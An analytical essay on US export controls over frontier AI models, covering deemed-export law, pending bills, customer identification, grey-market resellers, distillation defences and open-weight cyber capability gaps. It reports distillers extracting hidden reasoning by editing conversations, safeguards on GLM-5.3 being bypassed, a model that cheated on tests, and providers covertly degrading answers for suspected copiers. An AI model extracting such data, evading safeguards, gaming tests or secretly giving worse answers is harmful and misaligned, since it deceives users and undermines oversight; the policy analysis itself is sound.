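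These are good reasons to treat a model as a controlled item, but they do less to show that a person who uses the model has received an export. The old opinions come from a time when hosted software could not carry out most of a cyberattack by itself, and an agency can change its interpretation. However, BIS had not withdrawn the opinions when Commerce sent the letter.

Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a release because a customer can train a copy on the model's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay rejects this argument by comparing model access to sharing object code, the form of software that computers run. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct something like the human-readable source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object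 code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make model access one.

The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, because companies have distilled American models on a large scale at fairly low cost. But this objection applies much more to a company that collects a million answers than to a programmer who asks one question.

Opponents of the order also have a weak argument. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for widely disseminated software, but Anthropic had sold access to Fable without giving anyone a copy. A challenger would have trouble arguing both that customers never receive the model and that Anthropic has disseminated it widely.

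Sanctions law deals with services more directly. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Treasury Department already bans supplying certain cloud-based services to Russia. However, the act bars restrictions on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

Legion, the legal technology company with staff in Canada, raised some of these questions in federal court on 23 June. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after it regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, which was Legion's law firm.

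### Foreign staff at American laboratories

The law is clearest for the foreign engineers who build the models, and they may also face the most disruption. They can work directly with weights and source code, so the deemed-export rule can apply to them even if it does not apply to customers. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. Commerce partly addressed this in a letter on 26 June, which exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and its approved partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5.

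Just Security cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. The officials left the idea out of the executive order of 2 June after the industry objected.

Three days after that order, Trump took a milder approach in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also told security agencies to use several AI suppliers. He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The agencies' help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not require companies to accept it or bar foreign staff.

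Defence contractors and chipmakers have long employed foreigners under technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled information and how the company checks them. Just Security recommends that AI labs do the same and vet people according to the harm they could cause:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also face questions about their foreign contacts.
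- The few who can move weights or switch off safeguards would get the most rigorous vetting.

A lab also has to log what employees ask its internal models, because an unreleased model with few safeguards can produce new controlled information on request. In other industries, controlled information sits in files, so a company can record who opened them.

Some employees would still need individual licences, especially Chinese citizens, whom the exceptions for partner countries do not cover. The weapons rules are stricter and include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects labs to keep some employees out of weapons-related tests but let them use the models for other work.

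Customers would have similar problems if Commerce controlled access itself. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign contractor might reach a controlled model through an ordinary coding tool, and that some tools switch automatically to the newest model. An American company could then break the rules without anyone deciding to give the contractor access.

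### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule that removed the entry for weights also introduced new controls on remote compute access. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to firms with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

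The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such firms after buying the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence. Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

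None of the changes listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls access to models. The licence requirement applies to the movement of chips, and no chip moves when a firm in Shanghai sends Claude a question and a machine in Virginia answers it. The bureau describes its targets as overseas data centres.

Very large customers may be an exception. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and BIS says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, also suggests that BIS had running models in mind. If an American developer used hundreds of chips in Malaysia to answer one Chinese company's requests, BIS might argue that the data centre was supplying that company with computing power.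 But an ordinary API customer uses far too little computing power to reach the threshold.

BIS regulated the renting of chips by putting conditions on their earlier sale, which is clearly an export, rather than by calling the rental an export. The agency could put similar conditions on chips that serve models from abroad, but this would not work for models that run on chips in the United States.

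### Bills before Congress

Since 2024, members of Congress have tried to give BIS clearer powers. The ENFORCE Act would have let the agency control exports of AI systems that pose a serious security risk. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The bill's sponsor, Michael McCaul, said BIS lacked "the clear legal authority" to do this. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objected that the bill also covered systems that someone "could foreseeably" modify to be dangerous, which might include face recognition at airports. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

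The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over the internet if the Commerce Secretary finds that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This could cover foreign API customers, because they use both a model and the chips that run it. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules but would not need their approval. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

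The Senate version is much narrower. It covers infrastructure rented through the cloud, and only for users from listed countries such as China, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. It would therefore probably not cover questions to Claude. FDD Action was still campaigning for both versions in late June, according to its *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

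Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks power over remote access today. The bill is reasonable evidence that the House believed this, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would instead punish companies that copy models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models and publish their names. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign companies. The president could also freeze the companies' assets.

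If using a model remotely is not an export, putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would restrict its purchases of American chips and software but might not stop it from using Claude. An asset freeze would restrict DeepSeek more, because it would also affect payments and contracts.

| Measure | Could it reach ordinary API use? | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | No, it covered weights | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
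| ENFORCE Act | Unclear, it covered exports of AI systems | Approved in committee in 2024, then lapsed |
| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Probably | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate version | Probably not | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Model Theft Act | Only through sanctions on named companies | Approved in committee in April 2026 |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | No, except perhaps for very large users abroad | In force |

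Just Security expected that the Model Theft Act might become part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, names three export measures in the defence bill, all about chips or chipmaking machines.

### Private letters or a licensing law

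Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the use of private letters at a House hearing in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review licence applications. Kessler also said that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

The best argument for his position is the need for speed. An agency can take months to write a rule and consider public comments, while a hostile user can exploit a new jailbreak the same day. Publishing a description of the jailbreak would also help attackers use it, which is a reason for some secrecy.

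This leaves other developers to guess what would get their own models banned. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, the letter that lifted the controls includes no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

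Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power days before the letter arrived, along with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the standards and procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off.

One possible starting point is the draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June. Developers would publish their plans for preventing catastrophic risks, and independent organisations supervised by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). These requirements would apply to a developer wherever its customers were, so nobody would have to decide whether a model's answer was an export.

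Public rules can take effect quickly. The November rule did so on the day it was published, with comments to follow. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also put dangerous models in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that every developer could see the technical threshold. Congress could let BIS keep its emergency letters but make each one expire after 30 days unless the agency published its reasons and gave the company a hearing. This limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days, but Anthropic would have known the date by which BIS had to end or justify it.

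If Commerce bans foreign use of another model, a court may have to decide whether the model is "technology", whether the model's answers release it, and whether a rule about the military intelligence services of certain countries can justify banning Canadians from using it. Congress could settle the question of remote use by passing the House version of the Remote Access Security Act. If it passed the Senate version instead, a company in Legion's position could argue that Congress had considered remote access and given BIS power only over rented infrastructure.

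## Whether a provider can tell who its foreign users are

Even if Congress gave the Commerce Department clear power over remote use, Anthropic would still have to work out which of its customers a rule covered. A programmer in Toronto may be an American citizen, and her employer may belong to a company in Shanghai. She may be repairing a payroll program or collecting answers to train a rival model. A rule could depend on her location, nationality, employer's owners or purpose, and a provider has different evidence about each.

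### Location, nationality, ownership and purpose

A provider can look at a customer's account details, the network a request comes from, the pattern of use over time and the prompts themselves, according to CNAS. None of this maps neatly onto the facts a government cares about:

| Fact | Main evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, billing address | A request may pass through a server in another country |
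| Nationality | Passport | Most providers never see one, and many people may share an account |
| Corporate ownership | Company registers, the customer's own statements | The real owner may be several companies removed |
| Purpose | Prompts, volume and timing | The same requests can serve product testing or copying |

The June order depended on nationality, which a provider cannot determine from a request. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses that evening, but this would have cut off an American visiting Toronto and left a Canadian student in Boston with access, even though the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. To keep serving Americans lawfully, the company would have needed proof of citizenship from each of them.

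Even that would not have been enough for business customers. One API key can serve a whole company, or an app with a million users, and Anthropic may know only the company that pays. When customers buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, their requests go to Amazon, and CNAS notes that the developer may see little or nothing of them. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic could be sure of obeying it only by shutting down both models worldwide.

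### The companies' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI refuse customers located in China. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. It confirmed in February 2026 that it does not sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Anthropic's ownership rule bars a firm in Shanghai from buying Claude through its office in Singapore. But a payment card and an email address don't show who owns a company, so Anthropic has to research its customers or believe what they say. The rule also excludes a Chinese-owned carmaker in Europe that only wants help with its accounts.

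Anthropic enforces its geographic limits more strictly than its competitors do, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. The company bans accounts that it suspects people in China control, and users there often report suspensions without warning.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic now also asks selected individual users for a government-issued identity document, which an outside company, Persona, checks. The request may appear when someone tries to use certain features or during a routine check. Anthropic may store a scan of the document, a photo or video of the user and measurements of the user's face, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

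These checks would not have saved Fable in June. The policy Techzine describes exempts business and API customers, including the programmer in Toronto and probably most large-scale copiers. A driving licence usually proves identity but not citizenship. Even a passport check at sign-up does not show who uses the account a month later.

Anthropic chooses which customers can use its most dangerous models, such as Mythos. A company can investigate a hundred institutions far more thoroughly than a hundred million people, so vetted access gives it the best chance of knowing who its users are.

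### The Mythos leak

Unauthorised users can gain even this kind of access. In spring 2026, a small online group reportedly used Mythos without approval, although Anthropic had approved only a few dozen organisations. In *Anthropic’s Mythos leak hands enterprises a timely warning*, Stone (2026) treated the episode as a lesson for businesses in AI governance. Semafor's report about a China-linked group is separate.

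A developer that approves an organisation does not necessarily vet each person who uses the model there. If 50 organisations each let 40 employees and contractors use a model, 2,000 people have access, and the developer has probably met few of them. The leak was less serious than a theft of the weights would have been, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access. It is good evidence that vetting can fail, but because it involved one small group, it provides little evidence of how often vetting fails or whether a foreign intelligence service could get in the same way.

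### Transfer stations

People whom American developers refuse to serve can often buy access from resellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market in which these resellers, known as transfer stations, pass customers' requests to American models through other accounts. Chinese rules also forbid transfer stations, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, but public lists rank the best-known ones by price and reliability.

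Many customers of transfer stations are ordinary programmers and researchers who want help with code or a translation. A company that is copying Claude is harder to spot because its requests are mixed in with theirs. A transfer station can hide who sent a prompt and from where, but CNAS points out that it cannot hide the prompt itself, because the model has to process it. A provider can therefore sometimes detect a user's purpose more easily than their location.

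Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found access on sale for as little as a tenth of the official price. Resellers keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and partly by secretly substituting a different model for the one the customer paid for. They also keep customers' prompts and the answers, and sell them as training data. A Chinese programmer who uses a transfer station to get around Anthropic's ban may therefore be giving his employer's code to the reseller and its buyers.

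The available figures give only a rough idea of the market's size. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. A transaction could be a trial worth a few cents or a bulk order, and some buyers who paid for Claude got another model. Neither figure shows how many people use transfer stations or how much of the traffic goes to copying.

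Developers can close the accounts, but the resellers expect this, and one lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses, according to CNAS. Lawsuits are slow and must reach defendants in other countries. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. The Model Theft Act would also let the US government blacklist companies that supply fraudulent accounts.

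### Detecting unusual use

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large company. A developer can also look for links between accounts. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts at once and closes thousands or even tens of thousands in a week.

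An honest customer's usage can look much like that of someone trying to copy the model. A start-up may use its full allowance on the first day because it is testing a product before launch, and a hospital may send thousands of nearly identical prompts because it has thousands of similar records. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, told CNBC that the boundary between legitimate use and adversarial copying is often blurry, according to TechInformed.

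Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 10 million accounts and that 10,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, belong to copiers. Its screen catches 95 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest customers. It flags:

0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 copiers

0.01 × 9,990,000 = 99,900 honest customers

Only about 9 percent of the flagged accounts belong to copiers. The screen is quite accurate, but honest customers outnumber copiers by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate flags more honest customers than copiers. If the developer cut the screen's error rate to 0.1 percent, it would still flag 9,990 honest customers, slightly more than the 9,500 copiers it catches.

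If the developer ran all 109,400 flagged accounts through a second screen that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, only about 9,000 copiers and 1,000 honest customers would remain. But two screens rarely make fully independent mistakes, because a customer who looks odd in one often looks odd in the other. If the second check is a person reading prompts, about 100,000 honest customers also lose some privacy so that the developer can clear most of them.

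Under a rule against all foreigners, a passport check would flag mostly people the rule covers, because a large share of Claude's users are foreign. Almost all of them would be harmless, however. There would be fewer false alarms only because the government had decided to count every foreigner as a target.

Monitoring also conflicts with "zero data retention", which some businesses pay for so that the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. In September, Anthropic introduced a system for large customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This should reduce the loss of privacy, but investigators will probably have fewer records to examine if they discover a campaign months later.

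### Sharing data between firms

If a copier splits its requests between several companies, the companies could recognise the campaign by sharing information, as the September advisory recommends.

Several obstacles limit how much providers share about their customers. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the models' answers with the models' developers. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers, and CNAS says that how the law's exceptions apply here is unsettled. Competitors that exchange information about customers also risk breaking antitrust law.

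CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to declare that firms may share warning signs that don't include customers' content. The firms would exchange hashes, short codes computed from a prompt or an account detail, much as social media companies do to recognise terrorist videos. An ordinary hash matches only identical text, so the firms would need a kind that also matches similar prompts. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the government study the legal barriers before removing any, to protect competition and privacy.

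Sharing warnings about customers also spreads mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly flags a start-up and passes the warning on, the start-up could lose access to Claude and Gemini on the same day. And because Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models, a shared blacklist could help them exclude a small American rival as easily as a Chinese one. A customer would need a way to see the accusation and appeal against it.

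### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can also accept that some copiers will get in, and limit what those copiers can take. The most valuable material is the model's hidden reasoning, which copiers try to extract by manipulating conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes one such campaign. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or got into its databases. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July.

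On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them.

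One of the measures is "preserved thinking". Copiers had found that they could make Claude print its encrypted reasoning by editing the earlier conversation, so the server now checks the conversation and returns an error if anyone has changed it. Anthropic first applied this to API accounts created since 31 August, where it sees the most copying, and now applies it to every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This also protects honest customers, because someone who finds a leaked transcript cannot recover private information from the reasoning inside it.

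许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes the other measures for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic says its false positive rate is below 0.1 percent.
- Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits.
- Since 24 September, customers have again had to pay for requests that the most accurate safeguards block.
- Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

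Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Many programs edit earlier messages for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. Their developers have to rewrite the programs or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic can also block a legitimate request and charge for it without giving an answer.

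Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of business from distillers. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, even ten trillion tokens would be worth $150 million, less than 1 percent of its third-quarter revenue. A smaller developer might find it harder to refuse paying customers.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. If they can't see it, an agent that has stopped following orders may run longer before anyone steps in.

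These figures measure how much reasoning gets out, not how much ability a rival gains. Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning by Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the second scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by almost 9 points, but a copier restricted to summaries still ended up with a capable model. The results don't include a score for the student before training, so it is unclear how much the summaries taught it.

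Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They argue that most tests of such defences stop too early, because a real copier would go on to train its model with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, data easily available to any API customer improved a model's reasoning as much as the full hidden text did. OpenAI found that student models given exact reasoning stayed ahead in coding and defensive security work after light reinforcement learning. Both results could be right if the advantage shrinks as training continues. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that developers may do better with defences that examine many requests together, which again requires working out which accounts are connected.

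### Altered answers

The September advisory also recommends that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the stolen data less useful. A banned copier knows to open another account, but may not notice slightly worse answers that could spoil the training data.

Giving subtly worse answers is the riskiest defence for honest customers. In the invented example, 99,900 of them would receive such answers and wouldn't know to complain. Some might put faulty code into a payment system. The copiers might suffer less, since the agencies report that copiers already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A small business that asks Claude one question usually has no such checks.

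Anthropic announced something similar for Fable 5, though for a different purpose. It said it would quietly make the model less effective for customers who use it to develop competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Willison, a software developer, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced hidden interventions. By contrast, the company said its measures against distillation would be visible to users, which at least lets them object if they are wrongly suspected.

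### Error rates the developers could publish

The meaning of Anthropic's false positive rate of under 0.1 percent depends on what the company counted. If it counted accounts, fewer than one honest customer in a thousand is wrongly blocked. If it counted requests, an honest customer who sends 1,000 of them could expect up to one wrongful block. At exactly 0.1 percent, with independent errors, that customer would have a 63 percent chance of at least one.

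Developers could publish separate error rates for requests, accounts and organisations, broken down by country and language. An average could hide a high error rate among Chinese-speaking programmers in Toronto or Singapore, whose use may look more like that of the suspects. Developers could also publish the share of bans they reverse on appeal, though many people never appeal.

Developers can't easily measure how many people trying to copy a model get past their screening, because nobody has a full list of them. Developers could let outside testers open accounts, imitate copying campaigns and record how long the accounts stay open. The result would apply only to the methods the testers thought of, but it would be better evidence than the number of accounts banned, which can rise because detection has improved or because more people are trying to copy the model.

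If such tests showed that a developer catches most copiers and rarely disrupts other users, the government could target copying without cutting off Canada's access. If they showed that most copiers go undetected, officials would have a stronger case for limiting the most dangerous models to vetted organisations. A nationality rule would be unworkable either way, because an account's behaviour doesn't reveal the user's citizenship.

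## Whether cutting off access denies anything

Even if Anthropic could recognise and refuse every hostile customer, a foreign intelligence service could still download Kimi K3 and run it on its own chips, where no American company could monitor its use. At least seven Chinese developers publish the weights of highly capable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a think tank report.

Cutting off access to Claude denies an adversary only the capabilities Claude has that the best substitute lacks, and only until a substitute catches up. The value of a cutoff depends on how long that takes and what defenders do in the meantime.

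### What defenders do with a lead

In April, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

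A fix protects people only once they have installed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws and that attackers get an equally good model five months later. If defenders repair 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month, the number still open when the attackers catch up is:

1,000 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 444

If defenders repair only 2 percent a month, 904 are still open. The number left depends on both the lead and the pace of repair:

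| Lead | Flaws left at 15 percent a month | Flaws left at 2 percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 850 | 980 |
| 5 months | 444 | 904 |
| 12 months | 142 | 785 |

Repairing software quickly for five months leaves fewer flaws than repairing it slowly for a year. A government that bars foreign users but leaves its hospitals on old software gains little from the delay. It gains even less if the ban also stops allied programmers from finding and fixing flaws in widely used software.

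A lead also limits how much work an adversary can hand over to a model. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that pace continues, a model with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival can (2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8), and a model with a one-year lead can complete tasks almost six times as long. But if a network is so weak that both models can break in, a spy loses little by using the older one.

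### The Kimi K3 assessment

The British and American testing institutes measured this gap in July by running a small set of hacking tests on Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They published their assessment a week after Moonshot launched the model. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, but it [later did so under a custom licence], as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

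One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to executing arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over the target.

The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each model had ten attempts.

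| Result | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The 76 percent figure comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarizes a newspaper report. The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

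An attacker can partly make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each attempt by Kimi K3 had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time would need three attempts to reach 90 percent. The extra attempts would cost a government little, but in a real network they would also give defenders more chances to notice the attack. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely.

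Repeated attempts are less likely to help with the V8 flaws, since Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of them. So in July, a ban on the best American models could have denied an attacker a real ability to attack well-built software, but it would have made much less difference against a small, weakly defended company.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A hostile customer who can't get past Claude's safeguards may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses. The figures measure what a cutoff denies someone who can get past the safeguards, and a cutoff denies less to everyone else.

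### GLM-5.3 and the size of the gap

In August, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 and later released it as an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and supports restrictions on China, but other testers also found a large advance:

- CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.
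- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

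These results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 is far ahead of earlier open-weight models, but weaker evidence that it equals Mythos Preview, because a model can build complete exploits and still succeed less often than Mythos Preview does.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the older closed model that performed about as well as a new open one, then count the time between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability as well as hacking. The newest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch AI.

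| Source | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
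| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. It is less clear whether it has kept narrowing. Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the frontier in August, which is level with the frontier in January or February. Mythos Preview did not exist then, so GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with it on that index.

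The size of the gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

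Neither comparison is exact. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's ExploitBench score combines its results on each task across three revisions, so the score may not be comparable with the institutes' 32 percent for Kimi K3. Tests of how well models find flaws can also reward memory. In Irregular's tests of this skill, GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training in about 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether the problem favours open or closed models.

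### The argument that control is futile

Critics of a cutoff argue that it punishes honest customers while attackers switch to something nearly as good. Within weeks of the June order, they had evidence of this for finding flaws. The security firm Semgrep tested models on a common flaw that lets one user open another's records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, while Claude Code scored 32 to 37 percent, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could also find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos.

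Attackers have also used substitutes. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on foreign use of Claude would not have blocked access to that model.

Safeguards are also hard to keep on a substitute. Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch of GLM-5.3, say Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The House committee says anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

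The futility argument is strongest for weak targets and for finding flaws, and weaker for building exploits, where the best American models still lead. It also doesn't account for the wait when a downloadable model is still five months away. In April, nobody could download a model like GLM-5.3, so an attacker who wanted complete exploits that month had to get into Project Glasswing, find another closed model or do the work himself.

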